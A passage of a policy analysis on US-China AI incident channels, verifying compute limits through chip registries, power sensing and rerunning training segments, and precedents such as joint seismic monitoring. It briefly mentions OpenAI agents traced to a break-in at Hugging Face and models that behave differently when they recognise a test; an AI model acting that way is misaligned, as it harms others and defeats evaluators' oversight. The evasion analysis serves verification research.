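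Neither account defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House did not announce a start date for the channel or say what information the governments would share.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, whereas his September proposal had covered incidents that threatened national security. A costly failure at a civilian company might be serious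 without threatening national security.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

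Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff (2026) compares his account with Xinhua's, which reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention a military agreement. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported that Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. An understanding that only one side has described is harder to invoke later, because the other side can say it agreed to less.

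On 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

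It is also unclear whether officials met separately for the exchange promised for November. The Korea Times had taken the promise to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. The Board of Trade that the two governments agreed on in May has moved faster. It held its first meeting on 13 November and has a defined task, which is to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

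### Global rules and the UN Dialogue

At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had taken a similar position in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump's "joint guardrails" do not necessarily contradict this position, since an agreement between two governments does not give any international body authority over American companies.

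China supports global rules in principle. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and common technical standards. The Straits Times reports, however, that China objects to measures that could limit its ability to catch up in AI. China would probably object to a rule that froze training runs at their current size, because it would preserve the American lead.

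The United Nations has its own forum for such discussions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a 40-member scientific panel, and scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. All member states can take part, and companies and researchers can contribute. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and is meant for exchanging experience and finding common ground. It has no procedure for asking a government about a particular data centre.

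The UN forum and the US-China channel are therefore suited to different problems. A government worried about a training run would want a small, private group that could respond overnight, which a meeting of more than 190 states cannot provide. But other countries host data centres that American or Chinese companies could rent, and these countries are not part of the bilateral talks. The UN scientific panel could also supply facts, so that neither rival has to accept the other's. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, an American researcher who has negotiated with China, gave the lack of data as one reason arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI.

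### What a question about a training run would require

An incident channel built for accidents would not automatically cover the reference case, an undeclared training run above the threshold. A state that reports an accident often wants help or wants to avoid being blamed for an attack. An undeclared run, however, may go exactly as planned. The two governments would have to agree that a suspected run above the threshold can be raised through the channel even when it has harmed nobody.

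The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states concluded within months of the Chernobyl disaster, shows how much such an agreement has to specify. The United States and China are both parties. The table compares the convention's main terms with those needed to handle a question about a training run.

| Term | Nuclear accident convention | Question about a training run |
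|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Evidence that a run may exceed the agreed FLOP threshold |
| Who reports | The state where the accident happened, through a permanent contact point | A named office with legal access to the records of laboratories and data centres |
| Speed | At once | Soon enough to get an answer before the run ends |
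| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause and the details of the release | Site, owner, chips, dates and total compute, with some supporting evidence |
| Military activity | Notification of nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary | Military runs need an explicit rule |

The last row may be the hardest to settle. States could leave nuclear weapons accidents to voluntary notification because the convention still covered power stations, which posed most of the danger to neighbours. If the reference case exempted military training runs, a government could hide the run that most worried its rival by assigning it to the military.

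The office that answers would also depend on private companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the proposed system's lack of a role for companies was a key gap. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had no culprit to report during those four days. A deadline would therefore have to start when someone in the company knew, and the law would have to require that person to tell the government.

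Deadlines for ordinary diplomatic questions would be too long for short training runs. Suppose a very large site starts a two-week run, and the other government notices unusual activity on the fourth day. If that government takes three days to decide to ask and the reply is due within seven, the answer may not arrive until the day the run finishes. The four-year dispute over the Soviet silos did little damage because the silos were still there at the end, but a trained model can be copied and used long before a dispute of that length is over.

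Advance notice would remove much of this pressure. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the launch area and the planned impact area. The advance declarations in the reference case would serve the same purpose. A rival that already knew where and when a run would take place would need to ask only about activity that did not match a declaration.

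Finally, officials at both ends have to answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. These measures would reduce confusion about whom to call, but a government could still decide it is better off not answering. An agreement could discourage silence by treating a missed deadline as a breach of procedure, as it could a refusal to admit inspectors.

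### Habits of disclosure and substitutes for limits

Supporters of the dialogue expect small exchanges to make larger ones easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more. He also considers official talks important because Chinese institutions need approval from the top before they engage. Sun argues that an incident channel does not require trust in advance, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable.

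The Cold War offers some support. In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, the Soviet delegation largely worked from American figures for Soviet forces. By 1979 the Soviet government was willing to put its own numbers into an agreed list of missiles and bombers. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons then required detailed exchanges of data. But the Soviet Union made the 1979 disclosures during negotiations over limits, when it wanted something in return, so they are weaker evidence for what consultation can achieve when no limit is being negotiated.

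The opposing argument is that governments can use talks to appear active while avoiding commitments. A day or two before he and Xi agreed on a channel, Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was, which is consistent with that argument. Harjani thinks the channel is an easily achievable confidence-building measure but expects it to do little to reduce competition. Exchanges about testing could also go on for years without affecting the size of training runs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers some of this realistic. He values technical exchanges, for instance on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, because such exchanges could improve safety without binding limits.

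Talks take the place of limits only if governments could otherwise agree on limits. In late 2026 they could not, because the US government opposed global rules and the two countries had not even agreed on what to call the technology. Ending the dialogue would probably not have brought a treaty closer. The greater danger is that governments will rely too much on the channel. Russia, for instance, postponed a meeting of the New START consultative commission due in November 2022 and suspended the treaty three months later.

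It would be a useful sign if either government volunteered unflattering information that the other could not have read in the press. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent announced the dialogue, the United States publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the output of American models. If one government raises the next such complaint in the dialogue first and the other answers with evidence, they will have begun to use the dialogue as the United States and the Soviet Union used theirs in the silo dispute.

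## Checks that need the operator's cooperation

Without evidence, a government has little reason to trust a rival's account of what a data centre is doing, and most of the useful evidence is inside the building. To provide it, the operator has to let outsiders count the chips, read the meters or rerun part of the computation.

Suppose that in the reference case an American company declares the training run from the worked example, which used 100,000 chips for 100 days. The secretariat has to find out whether the company did that work, whether the same chips also ran another large workload that the company left out, and whether the country has other large, undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues would also check whether declared models and data meet the rules on their content, but Daley's agreement has no such rules.

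Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that could in principle complete all these tasks on its own. Three layers are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which is the only layer that can work without the operator's consent. A state that defeats one layer still has to get past the others, which have different weaknesses.

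### Counting and locating the chips

A chip registry lists every covered chip with its identification number, owner and location. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. They can track a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues would also copy a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit sites during construction to check for hidden rooms.

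A count can confirm that registered chips are where they should be, but not that the registry is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip location registry and seven include on-site inspectors, but the proposals pay less attention to finding hidden chips than to controlling known sites. New chips are easier to account for because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. If inspectors registered every chip there, the search for hidden clusters would only have to cover chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

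Chips could also report their location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A government may prefer this to foreign visitors, since the method can show which country or region a chip is in without revealing the building.

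The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could make another device reply in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem.

### Recording what the chips did

The chips could produce the record themselves. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could log each job and sign the log with the chip's secret key. The log would contain hashes of the code and data rather than the files themselves. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can work out the file from its hash. A signed log could therefore tie a finished model to particular code and data without disclosing either.

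*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working system of this kind. An engineer submits a training job to a platform, which returns the trained model with a signed record. Others can check the record's signature and compare its hashes with the files. The system handles tables and images, which are far simpler than the data used to train a frontier model. Its users also have to trust the platform.

Trust is harder to establish between rival states. China and the United States would each have to rely on records from chips designed by the other's companies. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

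A regime could go further than recording training runs and require approval before they start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proposals under which a large training run could start only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. No prototype exists, and it is unclear who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party did not respond. The reference case does not need this, because it requires notice of a run and gives neither government a veto.

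If the verifier does not trust a chip's own records, a separate device can monitor the chip. One proposal is to place a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for the verifier to compare with the declared work. Some versions would also block undeclared work. A government might then fear that a rival could shut down its data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

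*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would hash all data entering or leaving and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and, if challenged, produce any part of it for examination in a secure facility. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that the device was sending only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

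This device is meant to stop the operator from sending the finished model out unnoticed, but it would not prevent a secret training run inside the building. It works only if guards or cameras also prevent people from using another cable or carrying out a disk. Taps between the chips would give better evidence of the computing itself, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest version requires redesigning the hardware around the chips.

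### What power readings can show

Sensors outside the chips can provide evidence that the operator's software cannot falsify. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the chips' power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that measures a data centre's power. In the model, the meter can detect this pattern, and hiding it is expensive for the operator. But other work with a similar cycle also triggers the meter, because it detects the regular schedule rather than training itself.

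Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. A program used these samples to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models not used to build it.

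Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. For each test, they improved the program with examples of three disguises and then tried it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three tests. In the other, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until an extra rule raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheating operator would need more chips or more time.

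A verifier cannot collect examples of every way to disguise forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore builds a detector only from recordings of permitted work and has it flag everything else. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but if each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate of false alarms, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour and would have to look for patterns across many chips.

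The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording omits something the operator is allowed to do, the detector will raise alarms almost constantly, and the verifier will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips do during the recording.

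Even a detector that recognises training does not measure how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the rest for undeclared work.

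In their measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, power readings alone could not, in the worst case, exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule designed to avoid detection hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of that capacity. Under the strictest additional conditions, which include repeating the declared work at observed chip settings, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

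The 100,000 chips in the example could perform at most 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the same percentages apply to them, hidden work at 41 per cent would come to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, well above a threshold of 10^26. At 5.9 per cent it would be about 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, but an operator that kept it up would pass the threshold in about 200 days. Power meters can therefore limit how much work an operator hides, if the verifier also tests whether the declared work took place.

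### Repeating a sample of the work

An operator can regularly save a model's state during training. To test one segment of the training record, the verifier reruns the same code on the same data from the segment's starting state and compares the result with the saved ending state. The results seldom match exactly because different chips and software round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns customers checking a commercial provider, sets out a protocol that repeats blocks of training inside protected hardware and accepts small numerical differences. A verifier can check many blocks at once because each check needs only that block's starting and ending states.

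The verifier can repeat a random sample of recorded segments instead of the whole run. If 5 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier picks 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. The verifier then has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula to show that if 0.1 per cent of records are misreported, 3,200 checks would detect the misreporting with 96 per cent confidence.

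This calculation assumes several things:

- The operator has committed to the whole record, for example by handing over hashes, before it learns which segments the verifier will test. Otherwise it can correct those segments first.
- The choice is random and the operator cannot predict it.
- Repeating a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding one falls from 95 to 78 per cent.
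- At least 5 per cent of the segments are false. If only 0.5 per cent are, the chance falls to 26 per cent.
- The record covers all the chips. An undeclared cluster has no segments to test.

To hide a large run in a single declared cluster, an operator would have to falsify far more than 5 per cent of the record. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million of the ten million chip-days in the example, so about 29 per cent of the record would be false, and a verifier checking nine random segments would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The operator could reduce the risk of detection by spreading the run over twenty such clusters. About 1.4 per cent of the combined record would then be false, so checking 60 segments would give the verifier only a 58 per cent chance of finding a false one, and a 95 per cent chance would require a little over 200.

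The amount of computing this check requires depends on how the operator divides the record. If there are 10,000 segments of 1,000 chip-days each, a cluster of 1,000 chips would take two months to repeat 60 of them. If the segments were a tenth as long, repeating 60 would take six days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many saved states. To give warning before a run ends, the verifier would have to draw samples during training.

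Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to submit results it never computed but that still pass when the verifier repeats a segment. They list ways to detect code and data designed to cheat like this among the open research problems. Until researchers solve this problem, verifiers can't assume that repeating a false segment will always expose it.

### Showing compliance without revealing the model

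Repeating part of a training run requires the developer's closely guarded code, data and weights. One answer is to repeat it on a small trusted cluster that both sides help secure. The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that it can rely on the results. The operator controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, so that the verifier takes away only what the agreement allows.

If the agreement allows only a pass or fail result for each segment, 60 tests reveal at most 60 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, so even a dishonest test program could reveal almost nothing about the weights through its results. The operator must also block other routes, for instance by searching people for storage devices as they leave and shielding the room against radio signals.

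Confidential computing offers similar protection inside the chip. It keeps data encrypted and gives access only to a program that both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety tests. All the participants wanted the pilot to work, so it provides little evidence of how well the hardware would withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

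Scher and Thiergart favour having inspectors limit how fast data can move between groups of chips, which doesn't require any access to code. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be enough to send text answers to customers but not to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. This would suit data centres that an operator declares for inference only, but it would not help where the agreement permits training.

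Operators may also fear that foreign monitoring equipment contains hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple design, scan the devices, keep them off the internet and take apart a random sample. These measures could protect the code and weights, which are more valuable to a rival than the address of a data centre. They would not remove the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would still learn where the chips are and something about the buildings. States have disclosed sensitive locations before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

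### Whistleblowers, interviews and embedded evaluators

A secret training run also needs people who keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for several well-known models, including 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If a government used only 30 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, that chance would be 3 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but a state that planned to cheat would try to keep its team small and choose people unlikely to report it.

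A whistleblower programme could show employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they would recognise a false one. Regular meetings between verifiers and staff would make it harder for the employer to prevent reports. Interviews might also expose a violation that nobody intended to report, for example if two engineers gave different accounts of what a cluster did in March. Negotiators could limit the questions to a narrow list to protect other secrets.

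Staff could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, since tampering with chips or sensors requires people. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and quick to introduce but are unsure how well they would work. The methods would work less well if AI systems did more of the research, because fewer people would know about a project.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies. With enough access, the evaluators could compare a company's description of a training run with its internal records and what its staff say. They might also notice a large project that the company had not disclosed.

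Another state would learn much less from these pledges. They are voluntary and come from two American companies, so they provide no evidence about other developers, government laboratories or hidden clusters. China would have little reason to believe evaluators it had not helped choose, especially if American law could prevent them from reporting what they saw. The pledges could still help prepare for verification between states, because companies would learn how to give outsiders useful access without losing secrets, and evaluators could try out methods such as repeating random segments of a training run.

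### From a doubt to a finding

None of these checks is likely to produce proof on its own. If a declared data centre's power readings for one week are higher than its records can explain, the secretariat could ask the operator for an explanation, repeat segments from that week, interview the people on duty, and finally ask to visit. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks on a narrow question, temporary pauses and partial penalties.

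As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch off the chips if the verifier still cannot tell what they are doing. The verifier then confirms that they stay off. This is much easier than checking a computation, but it is expensive when the suspicion is wrong. At about $2 per chip-hour, roughly what Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, pausing 100,000 chips for a week would waste about $34 million.

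Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they discover on their own chips or territory, which would help show whether a government had backed a company's violation. A prompt report would suggest that a customer had acted alone, while failure to report a violation the government should have noticed would suggest that the government was involved.

### How soon the methods could be ready

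Published estimates range from methods that states could use at once to systems that need years of work.

| Method | Judgement of readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Possible almost immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | Permission to enter data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | Loyal or closely watched staff |
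| Hash recorder on a data centre's outside cables | A demonstration device would take a small team a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) | Closing every other route out of the building |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | One version could take less than two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) | Protection against tampering by a state |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Still needs research and development (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Forged records |

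*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whole agreements rather than single methods. It concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The proposed scheme would combine simple verification hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified data centre for confidential tests, so it resembles the sensors, taps and trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues describe.

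The studies differ mainly in what they expect verification to cope with. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that agreements may have to cover secret military work. Their system would therefore have to reach more sites, some of them very sensitive. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access, and argue that inspections can often replace technology that is not yet available. That would save time, but governments would have to accept intrusion that they have usually resisted.

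According to all three studies, verification could become workable with enough effort. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Miles Brundage is an author of two of them and Aaron Scher is an author of a different two. The studies' timetables depend on someone paying for the work. Scher and Thiergart made their two-year estimate for the secure processor in November 2024, and in March 2026 MIRI still described such a device as a proposed design. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for this kind of hardware in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

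The 2026 experiments are an advance on proposals, but they used single chips and disguises that the researchers devised themselves. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards, and he did not test an operator that studies the detector and adjusts its methods. A state could spend years doing this, with help from its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that they don't usually plan for an opponent that controls all of these at once.

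Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects, then having the best available experts attack the equipment, and only then mass-producing it. They suggest that intelligence agencies could take part in the attacks. These agencies probably have the most relevant skills, but one that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret and use it later. Each government would therefore need its own experts to test the equipment, instead of relying on its rival's assurance that it was secure.

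## Shared technical services

Governments that distrust each other's monitoring equipment could test it together before they agree on any rules. Joint testing is a service function, as is running a shared registry or data centre. Service functions are technical work done in common for all participants that places no limits on their conduct.

Unlike consultation, a shared technical service produces data that all participants can use. When the Soviet delegation explained its new missile silos in Geneva, for example, American analysts still had to check the explanation themselves. A service also differs from regulation, which limits what states may do. An office that records a new cluster of 100,000 chips provides a service, but it would be a regulator if it could forbid the cluster.

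### Why pay for data before accepting limits

A government that joins a shared technical service gives up little. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) says that the joint seismic work he led for over a decade neither replaced negotiations on a test ban nor committed states to begin them. Supporters of a ban could prepare for one, and opponents could take part without conceding anything. The service's data may also have other uses, as seismic records do in studying earthquakes. States that join early can influence the methods that a later treaty may adopt.

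Sharing the cost is harder when a few states gain most. Suppose a centre that analyses data on AI compute costs $40 million a year. The United States and China each value its work at $50 million, and twenty other countries value it at $1 million each. Either large state could pay the whole bill and still gain, so the others have little reason to contribute, and each large state would prefer the other to pay. But if the United States paid alone and chose the staff, China might not trust the results, which would make the centre worth less to both. Splitting the bill between them would help make the centre credible, and each would still gain after paying $20 million.

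### Twenty years of joint seismology

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and disputes over telling the two apart had helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. Experts met occasionally in Geneva to discuss the problem. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided after a meeting in July 1973 that such meetings would produce nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

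Governments had little interest in a complete nuclear test ban at the time, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief from VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification. They asked the Group of Scientific Experts only to specify an international monitoring system, and for political reasons limited the group's work to seismology. The experts met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and wrote software.

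By 1978 the group had a basic design that called for more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data, and international data centres to process it. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and would supply full recordings on request. The first summaries travelled by telex over the weather services' communication lines. The group then ran three large tests.

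| Test | Main period | Participation | International data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries by Dahlman's count, over 50 by Console's | One, in Arlington, near Washington |

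The first test showed that the weather network could carry the summaries. The second added many full recordings and exposed more problems, which the Conference on Disarmament (1991) described in a progress report. Of the 65,000 reported signals, about a fifth arrived late and more than half could not be matched to any event. All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. About half the stations were in or near Europe, while Africa and South America had few.

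The group responded by replacing the four centres with one and dividing the stations into about 50 that would send data continuously and about 100 that would send it on request.

In 1993 the Group of Scientific Experts decided to hold a third test, partly to inform the diplomats who would begin negotiating a treaty in January 1994, according to *Norway's NDC* (1996), a technical report from Norway's seismic research institute, NORSAR. Under their mandate, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, with a monitoring system based on the 1978 design. The Arlington centre ran until the treaty's organisation in Vienna could take over. The organisation received the last of the centre's software in 2002.

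### Whether the tests produced the treaty

Joint testing does not appear to have been enough to bring about the test-ban treaty. The group had a basic design eighteen years before the treaty, and talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1977 to 1980 ended without one. According to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations in the group still wanted its future work to take account of the state of the test-ban talks, but others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities.

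Full negotiations began only after the Cold War, when Russia, the United States and France had all paused their tests. Politics therefore explains why states negotiated a treaty, while the group's work helps explain how they finished it in less than three years and why its monitoring system took the form it did. Negotiators had a working network to examine and could use it as a template for the treaty's other sensors, which detect sound in the oceans and atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive material.

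The monitoring network also operates without the political agreement needed to bring its treaty into force. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* lists 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but eight more named states, including the United States, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

The group probably survived the Cold War partly because it accused nobody. The centres listed events, and each government could draw its own conclusions. Even after the 1991 test, the group had not yet studied how to use its data to tell explosions from earthquakes, although the progress report called this crucial for states that wanted to monitor a ban.

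American and Soviet experts took part from the early sessions. China did not attend the first four but was taking part by 1986. A group on AI compute could not wait ten years for China, because China would be one of the two main rivals.

### Measuring air pollution across Europe

In the late 1960s, Scandinavian scientists argued that sulphur from British and central European chimneys was acidifying their lakes. Eleven western European countries jointly measured the pollution from 1972 to 1977 and found that five of them received more sulphur from abroad than from their own sources.

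A larger programme, EMEP, took over the work in 1977 and included the Soviet bloc. Its stations sample air and rain by common methods, and a centre in Norway checks the measurements. A second Norwegian centre and one in Moscow combined the measurements with weather data and national emission figures to estimate how much of each country's pollution fell in every other country. Norway received far more sulphur than it sent abroad, so it had good reason to host two of the three centres.

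The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution endorsed the monitoring programme EMEP but set no numerical limits on emissions. The UN Environment Programme had paid part of EMEP's costs, but that funding was due to end in 1984, and voluntary contributions from governments were too small to replace it. The convention's first protocol, signed in September 1984, made contributions to EMEP's international centres compulsory for European parties before any protocol required them to cut pollution. Each country continued to pay for its own stations.

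In 1985, a second protocol required parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. EMEP's data alone cannot explain the agreement. West Germany had resisted such cuts until 1982, when alarm about its own dying forests changed its position, and Britain refused to sign despite having the same data. The parties together cut their emissions by more than half, but some would have done so anyway as they replaced coal with gas or nuclear power.

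EMEP had a clearer influence on the next sulphur protocol, in 1994, which Britain did sign. The protocol set a different target for each country, based partly on the damage its pollution did where it landed. Negotiators could not have worked out such targets without estimates of where each country's sulphur went. As with the test ban, political change made a rule possible, and the technical service gave governments more rules to choose from.

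In its early years, EMEP also accommodated Soviet secrecy by accepting estimates of the sulphur crossing the country's western border instead of a detailed map of its emissions. The 1985 protocol allowed for this by letting each party cut either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. States that refuse to list individual AI data centres might similarly begin with regional totals, although a rival could not use totals to find a hidden site.

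### Five possible services for AI

National offices could keep the full records of a common chip registry in a shared format and give a joint secretariat only totals, serial numbers and a random sample of entries to check. Even this would reveal how much computing power a state could mobilise in an emergency. China would have another reason to be reluctant, because an accurate registry might list chips that entered the country in breach of American export controls. The United States could promise not to use the records to enforce those controls, but China might not believe it.

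The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related arrangement in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check that a developer had filed this notice before renting it large amounts of compute. Recording the notices would be a service, but denying compute to developers without one would be regulation.

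Standard methods for counting compute would involve fewer secrets. Engineers can estimate the compute used in a training run from the hardware, as in the earlier worked example, or from the model. To estimate it from the model, they multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

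If 100,000 chips ran for 32 days at the speed in the worked example, the hardware method would give 1.1 × 10^26. Both figures could describe the same run, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory and redo work after failures. An agreement with a threshold of 10^26 would have to specify which method applies. An international standards body with American and Chinese members, such as the International Organization for Standardization, could host the work. It could test the methods on small, public models, so no company would have to reveal how it trains its best models.

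Joint trials of monitoring equipment would show what the equipment detects and what information it leaks. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on the threats to test against, disclose who funds the trials, and have independent teams repeat the results. A panel that both sides trust could handle sensitive findings and publish its conclusions and margins of error but not the methods. The trials could take place at a small data centre in a third country, using chips and code made for them. Even so, the trials would expose weaknesses that either side could exploit elsewhere, so a government might hold back its best attack and report that the equipment had passed.

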